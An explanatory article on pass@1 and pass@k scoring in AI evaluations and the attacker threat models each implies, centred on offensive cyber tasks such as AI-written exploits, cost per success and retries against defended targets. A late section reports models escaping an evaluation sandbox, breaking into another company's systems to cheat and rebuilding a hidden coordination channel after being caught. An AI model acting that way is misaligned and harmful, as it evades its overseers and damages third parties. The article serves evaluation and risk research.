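# Pass@k and pass@1 in AI capability evaluations, and the threat model each implies

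## What do pass@1 and pass@k measure?

Pass@1 and pass@k are scores for AI models on tasks that a model may complete on one attempt and fail on another. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@10 allows ten attempts at each task. Both are averaged over the tasks in a test. Both scores began in research on programs that write code. Developers and outside testers now also use them to judge whether a model can break into computer systems, repair large software projects or carry out research.

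A pass@1 of 6% and a pass@k of 75% can both be correct for the same set of runs. Pass@1 measures how often someone would succeed with a single try, while pass@k measures how often they would succeed with many tries if they could tell which of them worked.

Results vary from run to run because a language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely choice. Runs still differ at temperature zero, though in theory they should be identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At temperature zero, some agents' overall scores varied between runs with a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points. They attribute this to factors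 such as rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up following different strategies.

### Attempts, verifiers and selectors

An attempt, also called a sample, trial or rollout in papers, is one complete run of a model on a task, from the prompt to the final result. For a model that writes short functions, an attempt is a few lines of code. For an agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line, one attempt may include hundreds of commands and many false starts. For example, an agent that tries nine wrong passwords and then the right one in the same run has made one successful attempt.

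A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an attempt succeeded. In coding research it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Other verifiers are less clear-cut. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, scores every run and counts 0.75 or above as a pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, passes an agent only if it makes exactly the required changes. The benchmark also counts system errors as failures, so its scores combine the model's mistakes with faults in the surrounding system.

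Verifiers can wrongly pass or fail an attempt. In the customer service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a program compares the final state of a shop's or airline's database with the correct one. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules, but still passes because the final database is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the opposite error. The company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the benchmark scored it as a failure.

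An oracle is a verifier that never makes mistakes. Evaluators generally assume their own answer key is an oracle, which is sometimes a poor assumption. A selector is the person, environment, or agent that decides which attempt to use. Pass@1 needs no selector because there is only one attempt. With pass@k, a selector has to find a successful attempt among the failures before anyone can benefit from it.

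This requirement came to be overlooked as the metric developed. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line outline of a program in plain language, into working C++. The system could compile up to 100 candidate programs and run them on public tests, but it then had to submit one final program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The success rate rose from about 25% for the first-choice translation to 44.7% with up to 100 candidates. Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials.

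Two years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. The paper credited the metric to the earlier work, called it pass@k, and applied a looser rule that counted a problem as solved if any of the k samples passed the unit tests, with no need to choose one. Its test set, HumanEval, had 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

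Chen and colleagues wrote that pass@k can be read as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. Codex-S, a version of their model with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the best sample was chosen using the unit tests, and 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. The 99 extra samples therefore raised the score by about 40 points with the tests and about 7 without them. Better selectors than this crude one exist, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about treating pass@k as the success rate a user would get.

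### The formula for one task

Take a single task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the probability that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

When k = 1, this is p. Yao and colleagues proposed a third measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), for work such as customer service. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or p^k for a single task.

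Pass@k rises quickly with k for tasks of middling difficulty and slowly for very hard ones. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, at least one success is almost certain on the first problem, about 84% likely on the second and only 5% likely on the third. For the third problem, a hundred attempts raise the probability to 39%, and it takes 139 to reach 50%.

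### Estimating it from a limited number of attempts

The true value of p is unknown, so an evaluator estimates it from n recorded attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. The estimate for pass@1 is c/n, but estimating pass@k takes more care.

The most direct method is to run the model exactly k times and see whether anything worked, which is how *Claw-Eval* computes its figure. The result is right on average, but each task yields only a yes or a no, and Chen and colleagues set the method aside because the score then swings a lot from one evaluation to the next. Their alternative is to run more attempts than k and use all of them:

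$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction's denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n recorded attempts, and its numerator is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the estimate, which is the share of possible groups of k that contain at least one success. In the Codex paper, n was 200 and k went up to 100. k can't exceed n, because no group can contain more attempts than were recorded.

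This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Any particular group of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction is an average over such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap heavily, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value.

One developer has scored cyber evaluations as pass@12 from 16 attempts. If one attempt succeeds, pass@1 is 1/16, or 6.25%. A random group of 12 leaves out four attempts, so the chance that it leaves out the success is 4/16, and pass@12 is 75%. If two attempts succeed, pass@1 is 12.5%. A group of 12 contains no success only if both are among the four left out, which has probability 4/16 × 3/15, or 5%, so pass@12 is 95%.

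| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12, unbiased estimator | pass@12, plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% | 54% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% | 92% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | 97% |

The last column comes from putting the observed rate c/n straight into the first formula, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues specifically warn against. This amounts to drawing 12 attempts from the 16 with replacement, so the same failure can turn up several times in one group, whereas 12 real attempts would each be a separate chance.

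The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, even though it can give the exact answer for a particular result. If p is one in eight, the true pass@12 is 80%. With two successes in 16 attempts, the shortcut gives exactly that, while the unbiased estimator gives 95%. But 16 attempts produce no successes about 12% of the time and one about 27% of the time, and the shortcut then falls well short. Runs with more successes don't make up for this, because the curve flattens towards 100% and leaves the estimate little room to rise. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the shortcut gives about 68% and the unbiased estimator gives 80%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a laboratory that used the shortcut could raise a model's score just by running it more.

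The estimator is unbiased, but its estimate for a single task can be imprecise. With 16 attempts and k = 12, one success raises the estimate from 0 to 75%. If a model succeeds at a task one time in a hundred, its true pass@12 is 11%, a value the estimator can never return. About six evaluations in seven will record no success and report 0%, and nearly all the others will report 75%. These errors tend to cancel over many tasks, but when one task is of special interest, its estimate needs a confidence interval. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes the related point that zero successes do not establish that the true probability is zero. Anthropic also advises that when a frontier model scores 0% over a hundred attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

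### What the average over tasks hides

Everything so far concerns one task. A benchmark's score is the mean over many, and very different models can share a mean.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k. On a test of ten tasks, one model might solve the same task every time and never solve the others, while another solves each task 10% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. The first model's score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets, because more attempts don't help with the nine tasks it can't do. The second model's pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and with a hundred attempts per task it solves nearly every task.

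So nobody can calculate pass@k from a published pass@1. Milletarì and Kundu say to compute pass@k for each task and then average the results, because applying the formula to the pooled average gives a different quantity. Any error from using the pooled average is an overestimate. For both models, putting the pooled 10% into the formula gives 65%, which is the most any model with a pass@1 of 10% could reach in ten independent attempts. A model reaches 65% only if all the tasks are equally hard for it.

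Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the coding model DeepSWE-preview, run in the software framework it was trained with, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would have been 88%. A stronger agent, built on the model Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%, whereas equal difficulty would have given a pass@5 of over 99%. In both cases, a large part of the benchmark consists of tasks that the agent almost always or almost never solves, and extra attempts at those tasks barely raise pass@k.

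The two scores also respond to different kinds of improvement. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 1%, the task's pass@1 rises by one point and its pass@10 by nearly ten. If the rate rises from 50% to 51%, pass@1 again rises by one point, but pass@10 rises by only about 0.02 points. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result, using the share of tasks that a model solves at least a given fraction of the time. Pass@1 is the average of that share over all fractions from zero to one, while pass@k is a weighted average that favours the low fractions, more heavily as k grows. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving. The paper prefers the full curve, which plots the share against the fraction, to either summary. The mathematics seems to support that preference, though few evaluations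 publish the curve.

### The number of runs behind a pass@1

Pass@1 estimates the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The best way to estimate this is to make several attempts and average the results, so the "1" does not mean that the model was run only once. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of Python problems, notes that most code models report pass@1 but that the number of samples behind the score varies widely. The evaluation of the code model StarCoder, for example, used 200 samples per problem for openly available models and 20 for models behind a paid interface.

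Recent tables label scores "pass@1" without making clear whether they come from one run or an average of several. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on questions about images and videos and labels the results "pass@1". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first at 53.6%. For a control in which the same model answered without seeing the images or videos, the paper reports three attempts per task and a score of 6.6%. One run over 522 tasks can give 6.5% or 6.7% but not 6.6%, so that figure looks like an average over the three attempts.

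Averaging over repeated runs is less common than it should be for agents, whose runs are long and expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most papers run the agent once per task and call the result pass@1. When they repeated the same test ten times, these single-run scores spanned a range of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, so a reported gain from 31% to 33% could be luck.

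A published pair of pass@1 and pass@k scores may come from different sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that for one mid-sized Codex model the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which lowers the success rate of each attempt but can raise the chance that at least one of many succeeds. Tuning the temperature separately for each score is legitimate, but the gap between the scores is then partly due to the change in temperature, not just the extra attempts.

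### Independent attempts

The formula and the estimator hold only if attempts at a task are independent and alike, meaning that each starts afresh under the same conditions, with no information from the others. Milletarì and Kundu specify that the independence is conditional on the task. For someone who doesn't know which task the model is working on, a success on the first attempt makes a second success more likely, because it suggests that the task is easy. The pooled calculation above fails for the same reason.

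An evaluator can make runs independent by resetting the environment and wiping the model's memory after each one. Outside the test, attempts are often not independent. They were not independent in the experiments of Kulal and colleagues, which used an earlier form of the metric. When a program failed to compile, their best-performing method used the error message to guess which line was at fault and tried other translations of that line first. Those 100 trials were a search in which later steps drew on earlier ones, so no single p describes them.

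When attempts aren't independent, the real chance of success can be higher or lower than 1 − (1 − p)^k. A person who reads nine failed attempts and rewrites the prompt before the tenth may do much better, because the tenth attempt no longer has the same success rate as the first. If an early failure locks the account or alerts the system's owner, the remaining attempts may have no chance of succeeding, and the overall chance of success is then close to pass@1 however large k is.

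## Which attacker does each score describe?

Pass@k describes an attacker who can recognise a successful attempt and loses little from the failed ones. If either condition is missing, the attacker's real chance of success is lower than pass@k and can be as low as pass@1.

Whether an attacker can recognise success and loses little by failing depends on the threat model. A threat model states who causes the harm, with what means, and what they lose if they succeed or fail. An AI model with the same pass@1 and pass@k scores can pose quite different risks in the five cases below.

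| Case | Who recognises a success? | What does a failure cost? | Closer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person tests an exploit on their own machine | The person, by running it | Computing time | pass@k |
| A person attacks a live target | The person, on gaining access | Possibly the whole attack, if the defender notices | Between the two, and nearer pass@1 the better the defender |
| A novice can't judge the model's output | Nobody, until the novice tries it out | Time, materials, perhaps a failed experiment | Near pass@1, unless a tool or an expert does the checking |
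| An agent acts once, without review | Nobody, because the first result takes effect | Whatever the mistake damages | pass@1 |
| A single occurrence is enough to do the damage | Nobody needs to | Often nothing | pass@k, where k is the number of runs |

One operation can involve several of these cases. For example, an intruder might spend a week developing an exploit on a rented machine and then have only one chance to use it.

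### Working offline

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something it shouldn't. Developing one offline meets both conditions about as well as any task does. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and asked for working exploits in six scenarios with different goals and protections. Agents running on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 solved every scenario.

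Checking these exploits took no human judgement. In some scenarios, the exploit had to open a command line from inside the interpreter. The checking program listened on a network port and sent a command to connect to that port. QuickJS can't normally make network connections, so a connection could arrive only if the exploit had worked.

Heelan argues that success at a task like this will come to depend on how much model output an attacker can pay for. For this to hold, the agent must be able to search for a solution and check it quickly and accurately, both without human help. He says the argument is weaker when the search can't happen offline. During a live intrusion, the agent has to do some of its searching inside the victim's network, where one wrong action can get it thrown out and perhaps expose the operation. He thinks his experiments provide less information about tasks of this kind,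 which include breaking in, moving between machines and extracting data.

### The price of a success

When a failure costs only money, the attacker cares mainly about the total cost. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by Irregular, a company that builds hacking challenges for testing AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded.

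One of Irregular's challenges involved a misused encryption method. A state-of-the-art model solved it in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 a run, so each success cost about $224. Another challenge required the model to exploit a publicly known flaw and move from one machine to others. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the cost per success is manageable, even when the success rate is low.

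The cost of a successful attack includes the failed runs, because nobody knows beforehand which run will work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times on the code of the OpenBSD operating system, for less than $20,000 in total. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. But the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so it overstates the cost of a single finding.

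An attacker who budgets only the average cost of a success can still fail. At a success rate of 1.7%, $224 pays for about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance requires about 175 runs and $670. The estimates may also be imprecise, since Irregular doesn't state how many runs they are based on. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, and if the figure came from so few runs, the true cost could be several times higher or lower than $965.

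The cost also depends on when the attacker gives up on a run. Failed runs continue until they reach their limit, while successful ones stop when they reach the goal. In the $965 challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests calculating the measure at several budget limits to reduce the risk of overestimating it. If every success in that challenge came within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who abandoned each run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success.

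When a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular wants evaluators to report what they spent before stopping in these cases, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

The company lists four features of attacks in which money is the main barrier:

- The attacker can go after many targets, so some attacks succeed even if most fail.
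- The attacker can try one target repeatedly, because a failed attack may leave it unchanged and the way in still open.
- Failure has few consequences, since victims struggle to prove who was responsible.
- Defenders have to find real threats among harmless traffic and failed attacks, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack.

Each failed attempt may even put the attacker at less risk as failures multiply. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes how growing numbers of alerts overwhelm the human analysts who sort through them.

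Irregular also says its measure doesn't fit a skilled group, often one with links to a state, that wants access to one particular live system. A failed attempt can then have legal or political consequences, alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or close that route for good. For such a group, a very high chance of success within a few attempts could matter more than cost, so the relevant score is pass@1, or pass@k with a very small k. Live systems also have defences and monitoring that test environments often lack, which affects how often a model succeeds and what each success costs.

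### How much retrying adds

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows how far an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget and how much of that improvement depends on the ability to retry.

They call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or has identical copies of it, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. In their model, the attacker gets k attempts in a non-stateful environment and one in a stateful environment.

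The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available coding model. The main test was 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, drawn from a high school capture-the-flag competition, in which solvers prove success by recovering a secret string called the flag. The budget was eight hours (less than $36) on an H100, a processor for AI work. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds of interaction, the agent had a pass@1 of 58%. The best option within the budget raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

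The attacker had five options. Two were to make more attempts and to allow more rounds within each attempt. In the third, prompt refinement, the model reads its latest failed attempt and adds advice to the prompt for the next one. In the fourth, self-training, the attacker collects the agent's successful runs on a separate set of practice tasks and trains the model on them. In the fifth, workflow refinement, the model rewrites the procedure that the agent follows, and the attacker scores each version on the practice tasks.

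The table gives the average number of test tasks that remained unsolved under each option, at settings that fit within the eight hours.

| Option | Setting | Tasks unsolved, out of 36 | Needs retries on the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One attempt, 20 rounds | 16.2 | No |
| More rounds | One attempt, 30 rounds | 15.1 | No |
| Self-training | Five passes over 33 successful runs | 16.8 | No |
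| Workflow refinement | Two revisions | 13.2 | No |
| Repeated sampling | Ten attempts | 7.0 | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | Ten attempts | 6.7 | Yes |

Most of the gain came from retrying. Ten attempts cut the number of unsolved tasks from about 16 to 7, while the best option without retries left about 13. The headline figure of 40% therefore applies to an attacker who can reset the target. Much of that figure is the gap between pass@k and pass@1, because it compares many attempts with one.

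Small differences in the table mean little, because a second estimate of the baseline in the same paper gives 15.1 unsolved tasks. Extra rounds stopped helping at 40, and the agent often got stuck repeating one command. Wei and colleagues report that five passes over the self-training data improved the test scores at every k, but they also count slightly more unsolved tasks than before. Ten passes gave a higher pass@1 on the practice tasks but a lower pass@k at larger k, because the model's attempts became less varied.

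They also argue that pass@k from plain repetition understates the threat, since a real attacker would learn from failures. Prompt refinement did best in their comparison for this reason. Its attempts aren't independent, so the usual pass@k estimator doesn't apply, and they instead recorded whether any of the first k attempts succeeded. The argument seems right, but refinement's advantage in their counts was always less than one task in 36. Each refined attempt also uses more of the budget, which covers at most 15 refined attempts compared with 33 plain ones.

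The experiment also guaranteed that the attacker would recognise success, because the agent could submit a flag and find out whether it was correct.

### When a failure can end the attack

Many live targets allow something between a single attempt and unlimited retries. The attacker can usually try again after a failure, but each failure risks ending the campaign. A simple model connects the two extremes, using illustrative inputs rather than measurements of real attacks.

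Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for example because the defender notices and closes the route. Let S be the probability that the attacker eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without ending the campaign, and the attacker is back where they started, with the same chance S as before. So:

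$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,S$$

Solving for S gives:

$$S = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 50% |

If failures carry no risk, even an attacker with a 5% success rate eventually succeeds. If every failure ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success is pass@1. Between these extremes, the chance falls quickly as d, the probability that a failure ends the campaign, rises. At p = 5%, the attacker is more likely to lose than win once d exceeds about 5.3%, or roughly one failure in 19. A more reliable attacker is affected much less. One who succeeds on half of attempts still wins 91% of campaigns when one failure in ten ends the campaign. For attacks on defended systems, a rise in pass@1 can therefore matter a lot even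 if pass@k is already close to 100%.

Putting a limit of k on the number of attempts gives a version that contains both scores:

$$S_k = p\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

Here r is the probability that an attempt fails and the attacker can still continue. The formula reduces to pass@k for a single task when d is 0, and to pass@1 when d is 1. With p at 5% and twelve attempts, the chance of success is 46% if failures never end the campaign and 29% if one in ten does.

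The model assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that the attacker knows when one has worked, and that d stays constant. It also assumes that a success does its damage before anyone can react. The version without a limit on attempts also assumes unlimited money and time. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, d may rise if a defender watches more closely after seeing two strange failures, or fall if too many false alarms lead the defender to stop looking. Similarly, p rises if the attacker learns from failures.

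The model also covers only one target. If a failure ends the attack on one company but leaves others open, the attacker can move on. With p at 5% and one attempt per target, an attacker who tries 20 equally vulnerable targets has a 64% chance of breaking into at least one, which is pass@20 with targets in place of retries. An attacker who will accept any victim can therefore have a much better chance than one who wants a particular victim, even when both use the same AI model against equally strong defences.

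### When the attacker can't tell what worked

People often associate pass@k with supervised misuse, in which a person runs the model, inspects its results and decides what to use. Whether pass@k describes this attacker depends on whether the person can judge the results. If they can't, their chance of getting a working result is the coverage (how often at least one correct candidate appears) multiplied by the selection rate (how often the person chooses a correct candidate when there is one).

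Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a novice collects 20 of them. There is a 64% chance that at least one works. But if the novice picks one at random, the chance that it works is still 5%, the same as if they had collected only one.

Whether this problem applies to hacking depends on the task. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei calls success in cyber tasks unambiguous because the attacker has either breached the system or not. That is reasonable for a break-in, but less true of searching source code for flaws, where the model may output only a written claim that a flaw exists.

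In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) describes testing OpenAI's model o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of the code and asked it 100 times to look for flaws of that type. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, found no flaw in 66 and produced 28 false reports. Someone who picked one of its reports at random would have had about a 22% chance of picking a correct one.

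Given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But among the other results, Heelan found a report of a real flaw he hadn't known about. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. It took an expert to see that this report was worth pursuing, and even he might have overlooked useful results. Some of o3's earlier reports had correctly noted that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, but he noticed this only when he went back to them later, and he doubted he would have read every report carefully enough to catch it the first time.

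o3 had no tools in that experiment, so it couldn't run the code to test its claims. Newer agents can, and for some kinds of flaw the checking is now largely automatic. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access while a program runs, to separate real bugs from imagined ones. They had not yet encountered a false positive in their search of the video software FFmpeg. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and by the next morning had a complete, working exploit. Where software can do the checking, a novice can have something close to an expert's pass@k.

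An automatic check such as AddressSanitizer can show that a bug is real but not that it matters, and Anthropic still sent the most severe reports to professional reviewers before telling the software's maintainers. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* makes a similar point about flags, which give an agent a definite goal and push it to continue after partial progress. In real penetration testing, where a tester looks for ways into a client's systems, success is a matter of degree, and Irregular expects noisier results.

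In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a study in which non-experts used a frontier model to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps in a real laboratory. The two results don't conflict because they concern different tasks. A good protocol is a candidate, and someone still has to carry it out to learn whether it works for them.

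A skilled laboratory can use a model even if most of its designs fail. CSIS also describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 viable viruses, a success rate of a little over 5%. That rate was useful to them because they had software to filter the designs, DNA synthesis to build them and a laboratory to screen them. It would be much less useful to a novice who had to test the designs one at a time.

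### When nobody has to choose

An autonomous agent, which acts without a person approving each step, may not be able to discard its mistakes. Heelan compares a hacker's agent inside a victim's network with an ordinary agent that maintains a company's servers. Either can take an action that ends the job in failure, such as the maintenance agent deleting the live database. Pass@1 is the natural score for such work, except where the agent can test a step safely before taking it.

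For some harms, though, one bad run among many is enough, even if nobody identifies it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Nobody reviewed a set of escape attempts and chose one to use.

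For a harm like this, the relevant k is the number of runs in which it could happen, which may be far larger than the k in any test. If a model does something seriously harmful in one run in 10,000, an evaluation of 100 runs will miss it 99% of the time. Over 100,000 independent runs, the model will probably do it about ten times, and almost certainly at least once.

It is doubtful that the runs are independent here as well. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had begun using shared infrastructure to coordinate their exploits weeks before the attack, so one run's discovery could help the others. Noticing a failure also doesn't always stop the campaign. According to the same timeline, OpenAI discovered the activity after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which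 they later used in the attack.

### Should an evaluation assume the attacker's best case?

One could argue that a safety evaluation should ignore these obstacles and report what the most favourably placed attacker could do, because the evaluator doesn't know who will use the model and understating the danger may do more harm than overstating it. Wei and colleagues take a similar position. They want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and to show that this has happened. They add that American courts may expect developers to consider foreseeable modifications to a model, which would include cheap ones like those in their experiment.

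Attackers can also create favourable conditions. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a target, copies its behaviour and practises on the copy. Failures on the copy have no consequences, so the attacker can do part of the work offline instead of on the live system. An attacker who can't judge the results might pay somebody who can.

Some researchers think evaluations already lean heavily towards the best case. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, write that tests of security agents commonly measure peak offensive capability under generous budgets. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that capability alone can't establish risk, which also depends on how often attackers adopt a technique and how much harm it does. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.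 Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing attacks in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that writing the emails was probably never what limited attackers, though they accept that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the tools. This evidence predates the systems that now find and exploit flaws on their own, so it is a weak guide to current danger, but the distinction between capability and risk still holds.

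The best-case argument is strongest for things an attacker controls, such as the number of offline attempts, the prompts, the checking tools and the practice copies. It is much weaker for things the attacker doesn't control. More computing power doesn't stop a bank from locking an account after three wrong passwords, and a practice copy helps only to the extent that it resembles the real system.

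Suppose an attack has two stages. The attacker first needs a working exploit, which the model produces in 5% of attempts. The attacker then has to use it on a guarded network, where the model succeeds 30% of the time and any failure ends the attack. A hundred offline attempts give a 99.4% chance of obtaining the exploit, but the live stage allows only one attempt, so the overall chance of success is about 30%. Applying pass@100 to both stages would overstate that chance as more than 99%, and applying pass@1 to both would understate it as 1.5%.

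## Can an autonomous agent make use of many attempts?

An agent working alone can also attempt a task many times. It can write ten versions of a program, or abandon one proof and start another, and then submit the attempt it judges best. Whether the extra attempts help depends on how well it judges them, and several studies from 2026 measure this.

An agent can do much of this within a single attempt. If it drafts ten programs and submits one, its pass@1 already includes the effect of its own searching and choosing. A candidate is any answer the agent could submit, whether it took a whole run or part of one to produce.

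### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate two ways in which such an agent can fail. It may never produce a correct candidate, or it may have one in memory and submit a flawed one instead. Let C be the event that a run contains a correct candidate, and S the event that the agent submits a correct one. The agent can only submit something it has produced, so:

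$$\Pr(S)=\Pr(C)\cdot\Pr(S\mid C)$$

These two factors are the coverage and selection rate that limited the novice who couldn't judge a model's output.

An agent's overall score doesn't show whether it failed to produce a correct candidate or produced one and didn't submit it. An agent that scores 60% might produce a correct candidate in 60% of runs and always submit it, or produce one in every run and submit it only 60% of the time. Generating more candidates could help the first agent, while the second needs a better way to choose among them.

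Dahal and colleagues credit *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) with separating generating a correct candidate from selecting it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined the problem of imperfect verifiers in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024).

The 2026 study, from Meta, compares two agents that use the same underlying model and the same workers (the model calls or coding agents that do the work). The agents differ in how they decide what to do next. The Direct Control Agent makes each decision in one model call that reads the whole history of the run. The Meta-Reasoning Agent goes through four stages: it updates a short written account of what the run has established, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends the chosen work to its workers with whichever earlier outputs they need. At the end, both agents must submit a candidate that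 is already in memory.

Dahal and colleagues ran both agents on four benchmarks: 30 olympiad-style proof problems, the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 507 long reasoning problems from LongCoT-mini, and 200 ProgramBench tasks, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The budget was 100 model calls per problem on the first three and 1,200 on ProgramBench. Each cell below gives the Direct Control score, then the Meta-Reasoning score, in per cent.

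| Model | Proofs | Grid puzzles | Long reasoning | Rebuilding programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all twelve comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. A gain of 0.4 points on 507 problems means solving two more problems, and Dahal and colleagues don't claim that every difference is statistically significant.

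To see where the gains came from, they graded the candidates inside each run on the first three benchmarks. They left out ProgramBench because there is no agreed way to grade a half-built program. Coverage rose in most settings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose by 20 percentage points on the proofs and 10 on the long reasoning problems. The final score on the long reasoning problems rose by 9.2 points, so nearly all of the added coverage seems to have reached the submitted answers. The same comparison doesn't work for the proofs, because their final score gives partial credit and coverage doesn't.

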